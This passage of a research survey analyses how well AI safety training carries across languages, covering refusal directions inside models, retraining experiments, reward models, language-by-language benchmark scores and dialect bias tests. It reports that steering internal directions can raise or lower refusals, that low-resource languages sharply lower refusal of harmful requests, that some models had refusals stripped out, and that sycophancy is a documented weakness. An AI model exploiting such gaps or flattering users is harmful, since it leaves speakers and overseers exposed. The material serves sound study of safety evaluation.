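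## Evidence from inside the models and from retraining them

Developers do most safety training in English, so a model's safety in Hausa or Latvian depends largely on how much of that training carries over. If safety training teaches a model to refuse requests with a certain meaning, and the model represents that meaning in much the same way in every language, it should refuse those requests in Latvian without needing Latvian examples. But the model might instead learn to refuse certain English words and phrasings. And a model trained on very little Latvian may not recognize what a request means.

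*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that training multilingual models on English examples to prefer non-toxic text also made them less toxic in other languages. How well a model could match English sentences to their translations predicted how well the training carried over. However, the tool that scored toxicity didn't cover low-resource languages, so the experiment left out the languages where transfer is most in doubt.

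### Refusal as a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand of them. Such a list is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers compare two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular arrows, and −1 for opposite arrows. In thousands of dimensions, two random arrows are almost always close to perpendicular.

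To find out how a model represents harm, researchers average its vectors for many harmful requests, average those for many harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The resulting vector points from "harmless" towards "harmful". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that this direction largely governs whether a chat model refuses. Intervening on it could make models refuse more or less often, and strengthening it made them refuse even harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal, but one direction clearly has a large effect.

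### Three studies that seem to disagree

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found that refusal directions computed from machine translations of the same requests were roughly parallel across 14 languages. A direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also affected refusal in the other languages. When the researchers strengthened the English direction in Gemma 2, the model stopped complying with harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba compliance only fell from 58% to 28%. Similarly, *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that individual units that matter for safety in English also respond to translated requests.

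If refusal works the same way in every language, the gaps between languages need another explanation. The "universal" paper proposes that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. It measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for two tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But the explanation fits the paper's figures badly. Llama's score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet the model failed to refuse most harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

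*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) argues that models encode information about harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). From the high-resource to the low-resource languages, the refusal rate fell from 94.5% to 70.3% for Gemma, from 83.5% to 32.5% for Llama, and from 85.6% to 28.8% for Qwen.

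Aziz and colleagues then computed a harm direction v from the ten high-resource languages together and gave each request x a harmfulness score:

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the model's vector for the request. They measured how often a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one in the same language. Pure chance would give 50%. In most languages the figure was above 85%, including many where the model rarely refused. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful requests in English, so fewer of them reached the range where the model refuses.

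Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a bleaker conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took 7–8-billion-parameter models, computed a harm direction r_L in each language, and compared it with the English one, r_EN:

retained share = (r_EN · r_L) / (r_EN · r_EN) = cos(r_EN, r_L) × |r_L| / |r_EN|

The retained share is 100% if harmful and harmless requests in language L are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. For literal translations, it was below 10% in 11 of the 12 model-language pairs tabulated for Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a cosine of 0.46 and a retained share of 27%. Having native speakers rewrite the requests to suit local culture changed little. The directions for literal and rewritten requests had cosines of at least 0.95 with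 each other.

### Whether all three can be right

Both papers can be mostly right, because they measured different things. The 2025 paper computed its directions only from harmful requests that the model was already inclined to refuse, so its finding describes what refusal looks like when it happens. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so in a language where refusals are rare, their average mostly reflects requests that the model would not have refused.

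Harmful and harmless requests can also be well separated when the retained share is low. Suppose that harmful requests in English score 10 points above harmless ones on average, that scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the model refuses any request scoring more than 5 points above the harmless average. In a second language with the same spread, the gap is only 2 points. The retained share is then 20%, and the model refuses almost nothing. But a random harmful request still scores higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time. The scores can therefore still be used to tell the two kinds of request apart quite well, even though the model's threshold is too high for the second language.

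In six of the 12 model-language pairs, the retained share was negative, meaning harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average. These pairs included Llama in Amharic and Qwen in Amharic and Swahili. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite for the same model families and languages. One possible reason is that the studies used different layers. Oppong and colleagues report every model at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues used the layer where the direction had the most effect on refusal, which was 10 for Llama and 15 for Qwen. They also pooled ten languages instead of using English alone, and used different requests. Their harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions and their harmful ones from safety tests, so some of the separation could reflect topic and style. Settling this would require running both measures on the same requests.

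Oppong and colleagues' findings are correlational. They studied the geometry of the vectors instead of the models' answers, and they didn't change the vectors to see what would happen. A weak link to the English direction could cause missing refusals, but a poor grasp of Hausa could cause both the weak link and the missing refusals. The 10% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison language. If French retained only 30% in a model that refuses reliably in French, the figures for Hausa would look less alarming.

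Interventions are better evidence of cause. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that languages were safer if they shared more of the model's internal safety pathways with high-resource languages, and that disabling the shared pathways reduced safety most in those same languages. When Aziz and colleagues strengthened the harm direction, refusals returned in low-resource languages, although this took a larger increase than in English. This result alone is weak evidence, since a large enough increase makes a model refuse any request.

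Their more convincing experiment used a small classifier to decide which requests should get the push. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. Refusals of harmful requests in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.8% to 12.7%. Accuracy on exam questions barely changed. Such a selective increase in refusals would be very hard to achieve if the models' vectors held no usable information about harm in those languages.

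Still, "recognising harm" probably overstates what the models did. In Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the same three models answered only 23–35% of the exam questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Unless something was wrong with the test, they understood very little. A model could tell a question about explosives from one about cooking by recognising a few words, without understanding either question. The grader also recorded only whether a model refused, so many of the responses that weren't refusals may have been useless text, as they were in Dahir's Somali test.

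The cause of missed refusals also seems to differ between models. After the intervention, 94% of Gemma's remaining missed refusals were requests the classifier had labeled harmless. In 68% of Qwen's, the classifier had correctly flagged the request, but the push didn't make the model refuse. Better calibration would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

### What happens when researchers retrain the models

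Retraining tests more directly whether safety training carries over from one language to another, because researchers can choose which languages the training examples are in and then measure what changes in each language.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, did this with Llama 2 7B, which is now a very old model. They machine-translated an English safety dataset and trained on ten languages at once, five high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). One version was trained only to imitate good answers. Another was then also trained with a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The table shows the percentage of relevant answers that were harmful.

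| Version | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After imitating good answers | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After training with a reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Imitation lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and by 10 in the low-resource ones. Training with the reward model lowered it by 11 and 2 points, respectively. (The paper reports larger drops for the high-resource languages, apparently because it calculated them from the low-resource languages' starting rate.) Training on a single high-resource language helped only in high-resource languages, and training on a single low-resource language didn't help in either group.

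However, these rates leave out irrelevant answers, which were the majority in every case except Meta's chat version in the high-resource languages. After imitation training, only 37.8% of answers in the high-resource languages and 28.2% in the low-resource languages were relevant. Multiplying the averages gives a rough unsafe-response rate over all requests, which fell from about 26% to 22% in the high-resource languages and stayed at about 20% in the low-resource languages. So training did have less effect in the low-resource languages, but the model didn't give harmful help more often in them. Shen and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal.

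Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, got much better transfer between 12 European languages. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had removed, so that the effect of new training would be easy to see. They then used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model, to make a refusal more likely relative to a harmful answer to the same request. They trained on 2,889 examples per language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,400 new requests per language.

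| Languages in training | 8B model: six high-resource | 8B model: six others | 70B model: six high-resource | 70B model: six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The six high-resource languages were English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The others were Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

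Training on English examples alone removed most of the unsafe answers in every language. The larger model still had clear gaps, with unsafe-response rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, and training on all twelve languages nearly closed them. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough. That is a fair conclusion for the larger model, but the twelve-language run also used twelve times as many examples, which could explain some of the improvement.

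For the smaller model, training on all twelve languages left the highest unsafe-response rate in the six less-resourced languages, and English-only training did better. These results, from the paper's table, contradict its statement that training on all twelve worked best. English examples made the model safer in Latvian (6.2% unsafe) than the same number of Latvian examples did (8.1%). The Latvian examples also carried over poorly to English, where 35% of responses remained unsafe.

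English-only training, though, made the smaller model less likely to answer in the language of the question. The share of answers that did so dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. Refusing a Slovak request in English is safer than giving harmful help, but it is still a poor result. The smaller model's fluency and correctness also fell more in the less-resourced languages than in the high-resource ones. The larger model almost always answered in the right language and usually became more fluent, although its correctness typically fell. Scores on general exam questions barely changed for either model.

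This experiment's results are probably too favorable. Every training example taught the model to refuse, and Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't test whether it also refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The starting models had also been through Meta's safety training before someone removed their refusals. The new examples may have revived behavior the models had already learned in many languages, which is easier than teaching it for the first time. None of the languages is as low-resource as Hausa or Kamba, and Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource.

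*How I Aligned Your Model* covers far more languages and does measure over-refusal. The researchers trained models on 44 languages, first by imitation and then with preference pairs. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart that differed only in a few key terms. The results below are in percent and, except for the mathematics test, are averages over up to 60 languages.

| Model | Unsafe responses: before | After | Refusals of harmless twins: before | After | Mathematics score: before | After |
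|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 63.3 | 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 6.0 | 80.2 | 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 19.8 | 83.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 84.0 | 68.5 |

All four models gave fewer unsafe responses, and the drop was almost as large in languages absent from training as in those included. Both Apertus models refused fewer harmless requests than before, while Olmo refused about seven times as many. That increase somewhat overstates Olmo's problem, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. All four models also got much worse at mathematics, and the researchers suspect that this was partly due to the general training data they mixed in.

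The improvement is also largest on the researchers' own test, which they built by the same automated method as the training data, though from different requests. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, an outside benchmark of toxic text, Llama got slightly worse (from 4.4% to 6.1%), and so did the first Apertus model. Training evidently taught these models to refuse harmful requests of a familiar form in many languages, but it is less clear whether it made them safer in general.

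Consistency training works on the model's vectors more directly. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a term to the training objective that makes the vectors for different translations of a request point the same way. Ideally, ordinary safety training in one language then improves safety in the others too. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* notes that the method needs translated requests but no model answers in the other languages, which makes it much cheaper. Bu and colleagues report better safety across several model designs with limited loss of general usefulness. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also trains without supplied answers, using only the requests from XSafety. That benchmark's ten languages include Bengali and Hindi but no African language, so it can't show whether the approach works for Hausa or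 Yoruba.

Consistency training should help if a model has at least a rough representation of a request in Amharic that can be aligned with the English one. The studies of refusal directions leave it uncertain whether models have such a representation. If the vector mostly reflects which language the request is in, there is little to align. *AfriGuard* warns that badly written answers can look like refusals, so a method that made a model less fluent in Amharic could appear to a grader to make it safer.

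### Whether the fault lies in pretraining

If safety training works less well in Hausa, the cause could be the safety training itself or pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a large body of text. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that the cause is pretraining. They write that reward models are 49–50% accurate in low-resource languages, no better than chance, and that later safety training is therefore structurally ineffective. They want developers to build safety into pretraining and to involve the affected communities in defining harm.

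A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request. If R⁺ is its score for the better answer and R⁻ its score for the worse one, training minimises

−log σ(R⁺ − R⁻)

where σ is again the logistic function. The loss is small when the better answer scores much higher. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. At 50%, the reward model would push the language model towards harmful answers as often as away from them.

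Lucas and colleagues did no new experiments, and their figures match those of Shen and colleagues, so the claim seems to rest on one experiment with a Llama 2 model, machine-translated data and five low-resource languages. The reward model in that experiment had an accuracy of 49.4% in low-resource languages, or 49.9% with an improved training method, and only 63.3% in high-resource languages.

Later work confirms the gap but not the near-chance accuracy. *mR3* (2025) says existing reward models are still worse outside English. M-RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, covers 23 languages, but *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that none is low-resource. *Relic* (2025) proposes improving reward models in low-resource Indian languages by putting a few examples in the prompt, without expensive retraining. Someone should repeat the accuracy test with current reward models in Hausa,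 Igbo and similar languages.

Some later safety training could still work even if the reward model were useless, because imitation and direct preference optimisation don't need one. The retraining experiments of 2026 used these methods and greatly reduced unsafe answers in dozens of languages.

Shen and colleagues have a better argument for blaming pretraining. Before safety training, their model was about equally harmful in both groups of languages. A gap appeared after they trained it on balanced safety data, so a shortage of safety examples in Hausa can't be the reason. The argument is reasonable, but poor machine translation into Hausa or Kamba could have produced the same result.

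They also tested the idea by giving the same imitation training to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate was 68.2% in the low-resource languages and 55.0% in the high-resource languages, compared with 70.6% and 57.4% for ordinary Llama 2. Both rates were 2.4 points lower, so the gap between the two groups of languages stayed at 13.2 points. A stronger test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models on very different amounts of Hausa and then give both the same safety training.

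Pretraining probably limits what safety training can do. A model that can't understand a request in Kamba can't reliably tell whether to refuse it, and more refusal examples won't teach it the language. For languages that a model reads moderately well, such as Slovenian for Llama 3.1, most of the gap seems to come from safety training rather than pretraining, since a few thousand examples can nearly remove it. A lack of training text can't explain Grok's results, because Grok failed most often in English.

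More text does not fully solve the problem either, and the order of training matters. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes experiments in which further training on a new language weakened a safety-trained model's refusals, even though the new text was harmless. A developer who adapts a finished model to Hausa may therefore need to repeat the safety training, and should at least repeat the safety tests in the languages the model already supported.

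## Test scores broken down by language, subject and task

Knowledge tests are generally easier to mark than refusal tests because a script can check multiple-choice answers in any language. Accuracy is therefore fairly easy to split by language, subject or kind of task, but it is harder to tell whether a low score in one group comes from the model, harder questions or stricter scoring.

### Forty-two languages in one number

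Global-MMLU extends the MMLU exam questions to 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It relies heavily on machine translation, part of which professional translators and volunteers corrected. Reviewers also checked a sample of the questions and labelled as culturally sensitive those that require knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. MMLU comes from the United States, and many of the culturally sensitive questions concern American law or history. A model that answers these correctly in Yoruba can evidently process Yoruba text, but it may still lack information on the topics Yoruba speakers want to ask about.

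In September 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1, then its most capable model for general use. The model averaged 94.0% on Global-MMLU in a single run, compared with 93.6% for Claude Fable 5, 92.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 89.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic acknowledged that output quality varies by language but reported only average scores.

Many different sets of scores would produce that average. For example, a model could score 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the remaining one:

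(41 × 95 + 53) / 42 = 94.0

Nothing suggests that Fable 5.1 has such a gap, but the average alone can't rule one out. One language could score 25%, the same as blind guessing, if the other 41 averaged 95.7%. Similarly, the 0.4-point improvement over Fable 5 could be 0.4 points in every language, or about 17 points in one language and none in the rest.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor that November. Anthropic's developer documentation lists separate scores for this model in 14 languages besides English. It gives each model's scores as percentages of that model's English score. The averages below weight the 14 languages equally.

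| Model | Average of 14 languages | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

The smallest model's average score is 3.1 points below the strongest model's, but its Yoruba score is 11.5 points below. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same pattern with much larger gaps. Fable 5.1 is only slightly older than Fable 5.2, so its score is very unlikely to collapse in any of these 14 languages. But the table omits the other 27 languages in Global-MMLU, including Igbo and Chichewa.

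A bad translation could lower a Yoruba score even for a model that reads Yoruba perfectly. But Fable 5.2 did almost as well on the Yoruba questions as on the English ones, so very few of the translations can be unusable. Most of Haiku 5.5's 13-point shortfall must therefore come from the model, though some of it may come from clumsy Yoruba that a stronger model can still understand.

Fable 5.2's remaining gap in Yoruba, 1.5 points, is too small to interpret. Anthropic excluded up to 1.7% of the questions for any one score because they went unanswered or its safety filters blocked them, and these exclusions could have hidden or created a 1.5-point gap.

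### When each language has its own questions

Global-MMLU uses the same questions in every language. Comparisons between languages are less reliable when the questions differ. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* introduced BenchHub, a tool that sorts 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural content. The paper showed that science, technology, engineering and mathematics make up 76.1% of KMMLU, the Korean counterpart of MMLU, whereas more than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science.

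A hypothetical model might answer 90% of humanities questions and 70% of science questions correctly in both languages. It would score 80% on a test split evenly between the two subjects, but 74.8% on one with KMMLU's share of science questions. A reader comparing these scores would see a gap of about five points between the languages when there is none.

The same tool shows how much two models with similar averages can differ. The researchers ran 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions and selected the pairs whose overall accuracy was within five points. For each pair, they calculated a profile gap, which is the average size of the difference between the two models' scores across categories. If one model scores 80% in science and 70% in art, and another scores 70% and 80%, their averages are equal but their profile gap is 10 points.

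The median pair of models differed by 1.24 points overall, but by 4.70 points across subjects and 5.02 across skills. In 29.5% of all pairs, the model that scored higher in science scored lower in "art and sports". Someone choosing a model for a single subject could therefore easily pick the wrong one based on the average.

Some of the profile gap must be luck. If the questions were spread evenly over BenchHub's 64 narrow subjects, each subject would have about 515, and two equally good models would differ by roughly two points per subject by chance. The measured gap is more than twice that, so most of it is probably real. The true gap may be larger, because the program that labelled the questions got the subject right only 87% of the time, and mixing subjects together makes the differences between them look smaller.

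### HARMONY, a score for the average itself

Few people will read 64 scores for every model. *The Flaw of Averages* proposes publishing one extra number, called HARMONY, which indicates how well the average represents the different parts of a test.

Suppose a test has k parts. Part i contains a share w_i of the questions, and the model's accuracy there is a_i. The average accuracy is μ = Σ w_i a_i. The first step is to calculate how close each part is to the average:

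K_i = exp(−((a_i − μ)/b)²)

K_i is 1 when the part's accuracy equals the average and approaches 0 as the difference between them grows. The bandwidth b determines how fast K_i falls. It equals 1.4826 times the median distance of the accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02 (two percentage points).

The next step combines closeness with size, and the last measures how evenly the results are spread:

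p_i = w_i K_i / Σ w_j K_j

H = −(1/log k) Σ p_i log p_i

The sum in the second formula is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of evenness. Dividing by log k puts H on a scale from 0 to 1. H is 1 when every p_i is equal and close to 0 when one part has nearly all the weight.

For example, a medical test might have 80% of its questions on one subject and 10% on each of two others. A model that scores 90%, 60% and 50% on these subjects, in that order, averages 83%. The median accuracy is 60%, and the three scores differ from it by 30, 0 and 10 points. The median difference is 10 points, so b is 0.148. The K values are then 0.80, 0.09 and 0.007, the p values are 0.985, 0.014 and 0.001, and H is 0.07. H is very low, as it should be, because the average mostly describes one subject.

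The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

| Parts of the test | Accuracy in each part (%) | Average (%) | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 90, 60, 50 | 83.0 | 0.07 |
| Three equal parts | 90, 60, 50 | 66.7 | 0.72 |
| 80%, 10% and 10% | 80, 80, 80 | 80.0 | 0.58 |
| 42 equal parts | 95 in 41 parts, 53 in one | 94.0 | 0.99 |

In the third case, the average is exactly right for every subject, but HARMONY is only 0.58 because the subjects differ in size. The last case is more worrying because HARMONY is nearly perfect even though the model fails badly in one of 42 languages. That language's p drops to zero, but the other 41 still share the weight equally.

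HARMONY also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, because b grows with them. Three equal parts with accuracies of 67.5%, 60% and 57.5% would score 0.72, the same as in the second case, though their range is 10 points instead of 40. *The Flaw of Averages* presents HARMONY as a check on whether a score is representative, and it is reasonable for that purpose. It would be a poor basis for a safety requirement, which has to detect failure in even one group.

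The paper calculated HARMONY for 36 open models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, it grouped a benchmark's questions by how similarly the model distributed probability across the possible answers. HARMONY differed considerably between benchmarks. Benchmarks with lower average HARMONY also tended to show more variation in it between models (a correlation of −0.785), so an average score that represents one model well may represent another badly.

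When the researchers removed some of the similar questions, accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Part of this difference could be because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, and removing more questions usually changes a score more. The paper separately analyzes how much the number of questions removed affects the results.

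A regulator would also struggle with parts that change from model to model, since a limit on errors in "part 3" would mean something different for each developer. Fixed groups based on question content gave similar results for the 19 benchmarks, so HARMONY doesn't depend on using parts that change.

### Finding weak concepts automatically

Averages can hide large differences even within a single school subject. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, one model scored 54% overall but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* and point out that someone first had to sort the problems by topic. They propose a slice discovery method that doesn't need a list of topics.

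Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a program trained to break down a model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features. Each feature, or concept, tends to be active for one kind of content, and another program gives it a label. One concept in Llama 3.1 8B has a label about English Premier League football, especially the Manchester teams. For each concept c, the researchers calculate a score on a benchmark:

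score(c) = Σ m_i s_ci / Σ s_ci

Here m_i is the model's result on question i, from 0 to 1, and s_ci is the average strength of the concept across the question's tokens. Suppose a concept has a strength of 0.6 in one question, 0.3 in a second and 0.1 in a third, and the model gets only the third right. The concept's score is then 0.1/1.0, or 10%. The researchers average the scores over the benchmarks where the concept appears, giving each benchmark equal weight.

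In five open models, the method found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, including sycophancy, and pointed to new ones. Finding the known weaknesses is encouraging because the method worked without a list of things to look for.

The same concepts can also show what a set of benchmarks leaves out. Across ten common benchmarks, football and starting new conversations were among the best-covered concepts for Llama. Concepts about the assistant's own instructions and about keeping professional boundaries in roleplay had some of the lowest coverage. The benchmarks missed 314 concepts entirely, including some about law, so a model could have a serious weakness in those areas without losing points on any of the ten.

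A low score shows only that a concept and wrong answers occur together. Questions about football, for example, might be hard because they ask for obscure dates. Scores for rare concepts are also noisy, since a concept active in only one question can only score 0 or 100% if answers are marked simply right or wrong. Bohacek and colleagues define a model gap as a concept that scores below about 0.7%, and concepts that appear in very few questions will fall below that most easily. A developer should therefore test a suspected weak concept with new questions before concluding that the weakness is real.

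Bohacek and colleagues note that the method can find gaps only for concepts the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder trained on little Hausa would probably have few concepts specific to Hausa, so the method could miss the groups that also have the fewest ready-made tests.

### One model on different tasks

Differences between tasks can be far larger than differences between languages. Anthropic reported these results for Claude Fable 5.1.

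| Test | What the model has to do | What the score counts | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer the rule behind a few pairs of grids and apply it to a new one | Puzzles solved | 97.5 |
| Global-MMLU | Answer exam questions in 42 languages | Correct answers | 94.0 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Produce a legal document from a file of source material | Criteria met | 90.81 |
| Toolathlon | Complete office and research tasks with software tools | Tasks completed, average of three tries | 77.8 |
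| AutomationBench | Carry out a business workflow in a simulated company | Workflows with every check passed | 31.4 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | The same legal tasks | Tasks with every criterion met | 19.09 |

The two legal scores come from the same work. Each task has between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56, and a judge model checks the document against each one. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of criteria on average but met all of them in only 19.09% of tasks, a gap of more than 70 points that comes entirely from the scoring rule.

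Together, the two figures show that the model's errors cluster, with some tasks entirely right and others missing many criteria. If the model met each criterion independently with a probability of 0.9081, it would fully pass a task with 56 criteria only about 0.5% of the time, and even one with 23 criteria only 11% of the time. It actually passed 19% of tasks. A breakdown by the benchmark's 24 areas of law might reveal where the errors cluster, but Anthropic gives only the overall figures.

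Which score matters depends on the user. A lawyer who checks and corrects every draft may care most about the share of criteria met, while someone who sends the document unread needs every criterion met. A requirement should specify which score it uses, because Fable 5.1 would meet a 10% limit on failures if each criterion were counted separately, but would far exceed it if missing any criterion counted as failing the whole document.

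AutomationBench also gives credit only for a perfect result. The model has to find the right functions among 47 apps, make dozens of calls in sequence, follow company policies and ignore planted distractions. A model that got each of 30 independent steps right 96% of the time would complete only 29% of such workflows. A score of 31.4% can therefore reflect few errors per step, and it doesn't show that the model is three times as good at grid puzzles as at office work.

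Comparing models on the same test removes much of this problem, because the tasks and scoring rule stay the same. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the new model scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. That is 20 points more than Fable 5.1 scored, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did slightly better, at 53.9%, but it scored 8.7 points lower than Fable 5.2 on FrontierSWE v2, a coding test.

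Even on one set of tasks, the scoring rule can change which model scores higher. On AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, Fable 5.2 satisfied 66.1% of the written criteria, compared with 61.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating (1800 against 1785), which is based on head-to-head comparisons. Presentation may explain the difference. In Anthropic's earlier results on this test, Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 on criteria and analysis but trailed it on presentation.

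The difficulty of the problems can affect a score as much as the scoring rule does. BioMysteryBench tests models on biological puzzles that they must solve from raw data, and it separates the problems that human experts solved from those they didn't. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, scored 90.3% on the first set and 44.1% on the second. Both sets cover biology, so a lower biology score on another test could just mean that its problems were harder.

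Scores can also depend on how a test handles refusals. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that this affected the model's standing in independent tests. The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, but still set a record with 53% because another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Its standing fell significantly in tests that counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. In another group of tests, the handling of refusals only moved the overall score from 75.14% to 74%.

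Refusals are especially likely to distort scores broken down by subject. Fable's safety filters target biology and cybersecurity, so refusals will probably concentrate there. Counting them as wrong answers could make the model look ignorant of biology. Passing the refused questions to another model would hide that biologists get a different model from the one they chose. Counting wrong answers and refusals separately would avoid both problems.

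### What ready-made categories leave out

Breaking down a model's scores can prove that it does badly in some group, but not that it does well in every group, because a high score for Arabic, for instance, may hide a low one for Moroccan Arabic.

Benchmark authors also choose categories for their own purposes, and the labels often describe the contents poorly. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* found that 65.1% of the English questions in BenchHub fell outside the subjects their benchmarks advertised. A general question-answering set contained questions about Indian currency, and a test of software tool use required knowledge of old basketball rosters. A model that failed those basketball questions would seem bad at using tools. Relabelling each question helps only with the subjects on the new list.

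Most breakdowns also cover one dimension at a time. Fable 5.1 has a score for legal work and a score for 42 languages, but these can't be combined to estimate how well it drafts a contract in Yoruba. The language score comes from Global-MMLU, where the model reads a question and picks an answer, while drafting a contract means writing several pages in the language without leaving anything out.

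## Experiments that change only the dialect or the user

An accuracy score for English averages over people who write very differently, and most test questions are in standard American English. To test whether this matters, researchers use prompts that differ only in the dialect of the question or in the information given about the person asking.

These experiments can reveal three harms: a wrong answer, a needless refusal, and a different judgement of the person, such as a lower rating of their intelligence. These harms need to be counted separately, because a model may refuse a question it could answer, and a model that answers every question correctly in every dialect could still rate some speakers as less intelligent.

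### Exam questions in six English dialects

In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) translated questions from three tests into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. They used a program called Multi-VALUE, which applies grammatical rules for each dialect. For example, it changes "She is always studying" to "She always be studying" in African American English. The answer options stayed in standard English.

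The researchers tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. On MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by roughly 7 to 20 percentage points in African American and Singaporean English. These figures overstate the loss because accuracy on the selected questions starts at 100% and can only fall, and because the calculation ignores questions that the model got wrong in standard English but right in the dialect. The table shows both ways of counting for Singaporean English, in percent.

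| Model | Standard English, all questions | Singaporean English, all questions | Singaporean English, only questions answered correctly in standard English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 34.1 | 34.1 | 78.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3 | 58.5 | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.5 | 68.7 | 88.8 |

More than a fifth of Gemma's correct answers became wrong, but its overall accuracy didn't change, so about as many wrong answers must have become correct. Its accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the correct answers it lost were probably lucky guesses. GPT-4o mini went from right to wrong on about 8% of all questions and from wrong to right on about 5%, so a user who switched to Singaporean English would get about three more wrong answers per hundred questions.

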